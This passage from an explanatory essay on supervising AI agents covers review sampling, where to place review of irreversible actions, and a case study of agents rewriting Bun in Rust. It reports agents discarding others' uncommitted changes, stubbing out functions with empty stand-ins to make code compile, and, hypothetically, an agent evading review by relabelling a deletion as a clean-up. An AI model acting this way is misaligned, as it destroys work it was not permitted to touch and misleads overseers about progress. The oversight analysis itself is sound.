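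Sampling previously chosen plans is much more efficient. If she checks the chosen plans from 300 mornings and finds no faults, the 1% limit applies to chosen plans. That limit holds only while the planner, the evaluator, the number of candidates and the kind of delivery stay the same. If the company switches from 100 candidates a day to 10,000, the plans chosen before the switch are no longer a fair sample of those chosen after it. A company that migrates its database once has no earlier chosen plans to check.

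### Spending review time where mistakes are permanent

An overseer can also review only the few steps that matter most. Suppose the migration consists of 10,000 actions, of which 12 can't be undone. If each action takes ten minutes to review, the head of IT needs two hours for those 12 and nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. Fewer requests would also reduce approval fatigue. Passi and Singh argue that useful oversight needs deliberate points of friction, and that the hard part is deciding where to put them.

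Irreversibility alone is a poor guide, because many permanent actions are trivial. She could multiply the chance of a mistake by its cost.

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old database | 1% | €500,000 | €5,000 |
| Email all customers | 5% | €2,000 | €100 |
| Rename a temporary table | 5% | €20 | €1 |

The chances are guesses, but even if her guess about the deletion is ten times too high, it still deserves the most attention.

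If the company keeps a backup for 30 days, it can undo a deletion only during that time, so she should check the new database again just before the backup expires.

The agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions count as permanent, since it could then avoid review by describing a deletion as a clean-up. The software that controls the tools can label the actions instead. Labelling each action would still miss harm that builds up from many small ones, as when several copying jobs, each harmless alone, together stop the invoices. A limit on totals, such as a pause after every 10,000 changed records, would catch some of these cases.

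### The rewrite of Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is an example of approving a process. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising AI agents that translated Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. His account isn't independent, because he wrote the first version of Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the agents.

The original program had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner ran about 50 workflows in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code, with up to 64 agents working at once. The change added 1,009,272 lines. At two seconds per line, one person would need about 14 weeks of full-time work to read them all.

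Sumner put much of his effort into the instructions. He spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig's patterns into Rust, and had agents write a second guide to how the program manages memory. He read the guides and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. When something went wrong, he changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

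| Check | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Bun's existing tests | Over a million individual checks on each of three systems he lists, with no tests skipped or deleted |
| AI reviewers | All the new code, with at least two reviewers per author, who saw only the change and had to look for faults |
| Sumner himself | The guides, the workflows' output, whether the reviewers were catching mistakes, and "a lot of the code" beside the original |

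He added several rules only after agents had caused trouble. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared one copy of the code began running commands that shelved or discarded uncommitted changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

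By July, he knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust removes from the finished product, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but sometimes broke in the version for users. Another fault arose when an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Comparing the two versions side by side is a poor way to catch faults like the first one, because the lines match.

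The 19 known faults are a minimum. Bun's September release fixed 202 issues (*Bun v1.4.1*, 2026), but that total doesn't separate translation mistakes from older faults. In Sumner's favour, the new version fixed 128 bugs present in the old one. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, found in its own tests that the new version behaved better than the previous release. Prisma still wanted people to review the translated code in small pieces and to audit the "unsafe" parts, where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. These parts made up about 4% of the code in July.

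Few projects are this easy to supervise by setting limits. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner could merge the new code without releasing it, so the old version stayed available while he looked for faults. The agents weren't choosing among thousands of different plans, because he had already decided on a close translation. A company that wants a new delivery network, for example, has no earlier version to compare it with.

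### Do limits require foreseeing the plans?

People write limits because they can't review every plan a search produces, but to write them they have to guess what those plans might be. This objection is hard to answer if the limits are a list of forbidden harms, because the list will omit any harm nobody thought of, such as the delayed invoices.

Other limits need less foresight. To list the permitted actions, she has to know what the migration requires but not every way it could go wrong. She could also limit the copying to half of each server's capacity. This would probably protect the invoices and anything else running on those servers, even if nobody thought of them. But if copying then took twice as long, the 17-hour schedule would take 34 hours and miss the 18-hour deadline. Like MONA, broad limits exclude some good plans along with the bad ones.

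Sumner didn't foresee how his agents would misbehave either. He could add rules as he went because he noticed the trouble quickly and the lost work was easy to redo. The same approach would be reckless if the first mistake could destroy customer records, and it wouldn't help with faults that nobody notices.

For the migration, the head of IT could keep a copy of the old database that the agent can't reach and update it every hour. The company could then recover nearly all lost records, so she wouldn't have to imagine every way a plan could lose them. But the copy wouldn't help with the delayed invoices, so someone who knows what else runs on those servers should still read the chosen plan.
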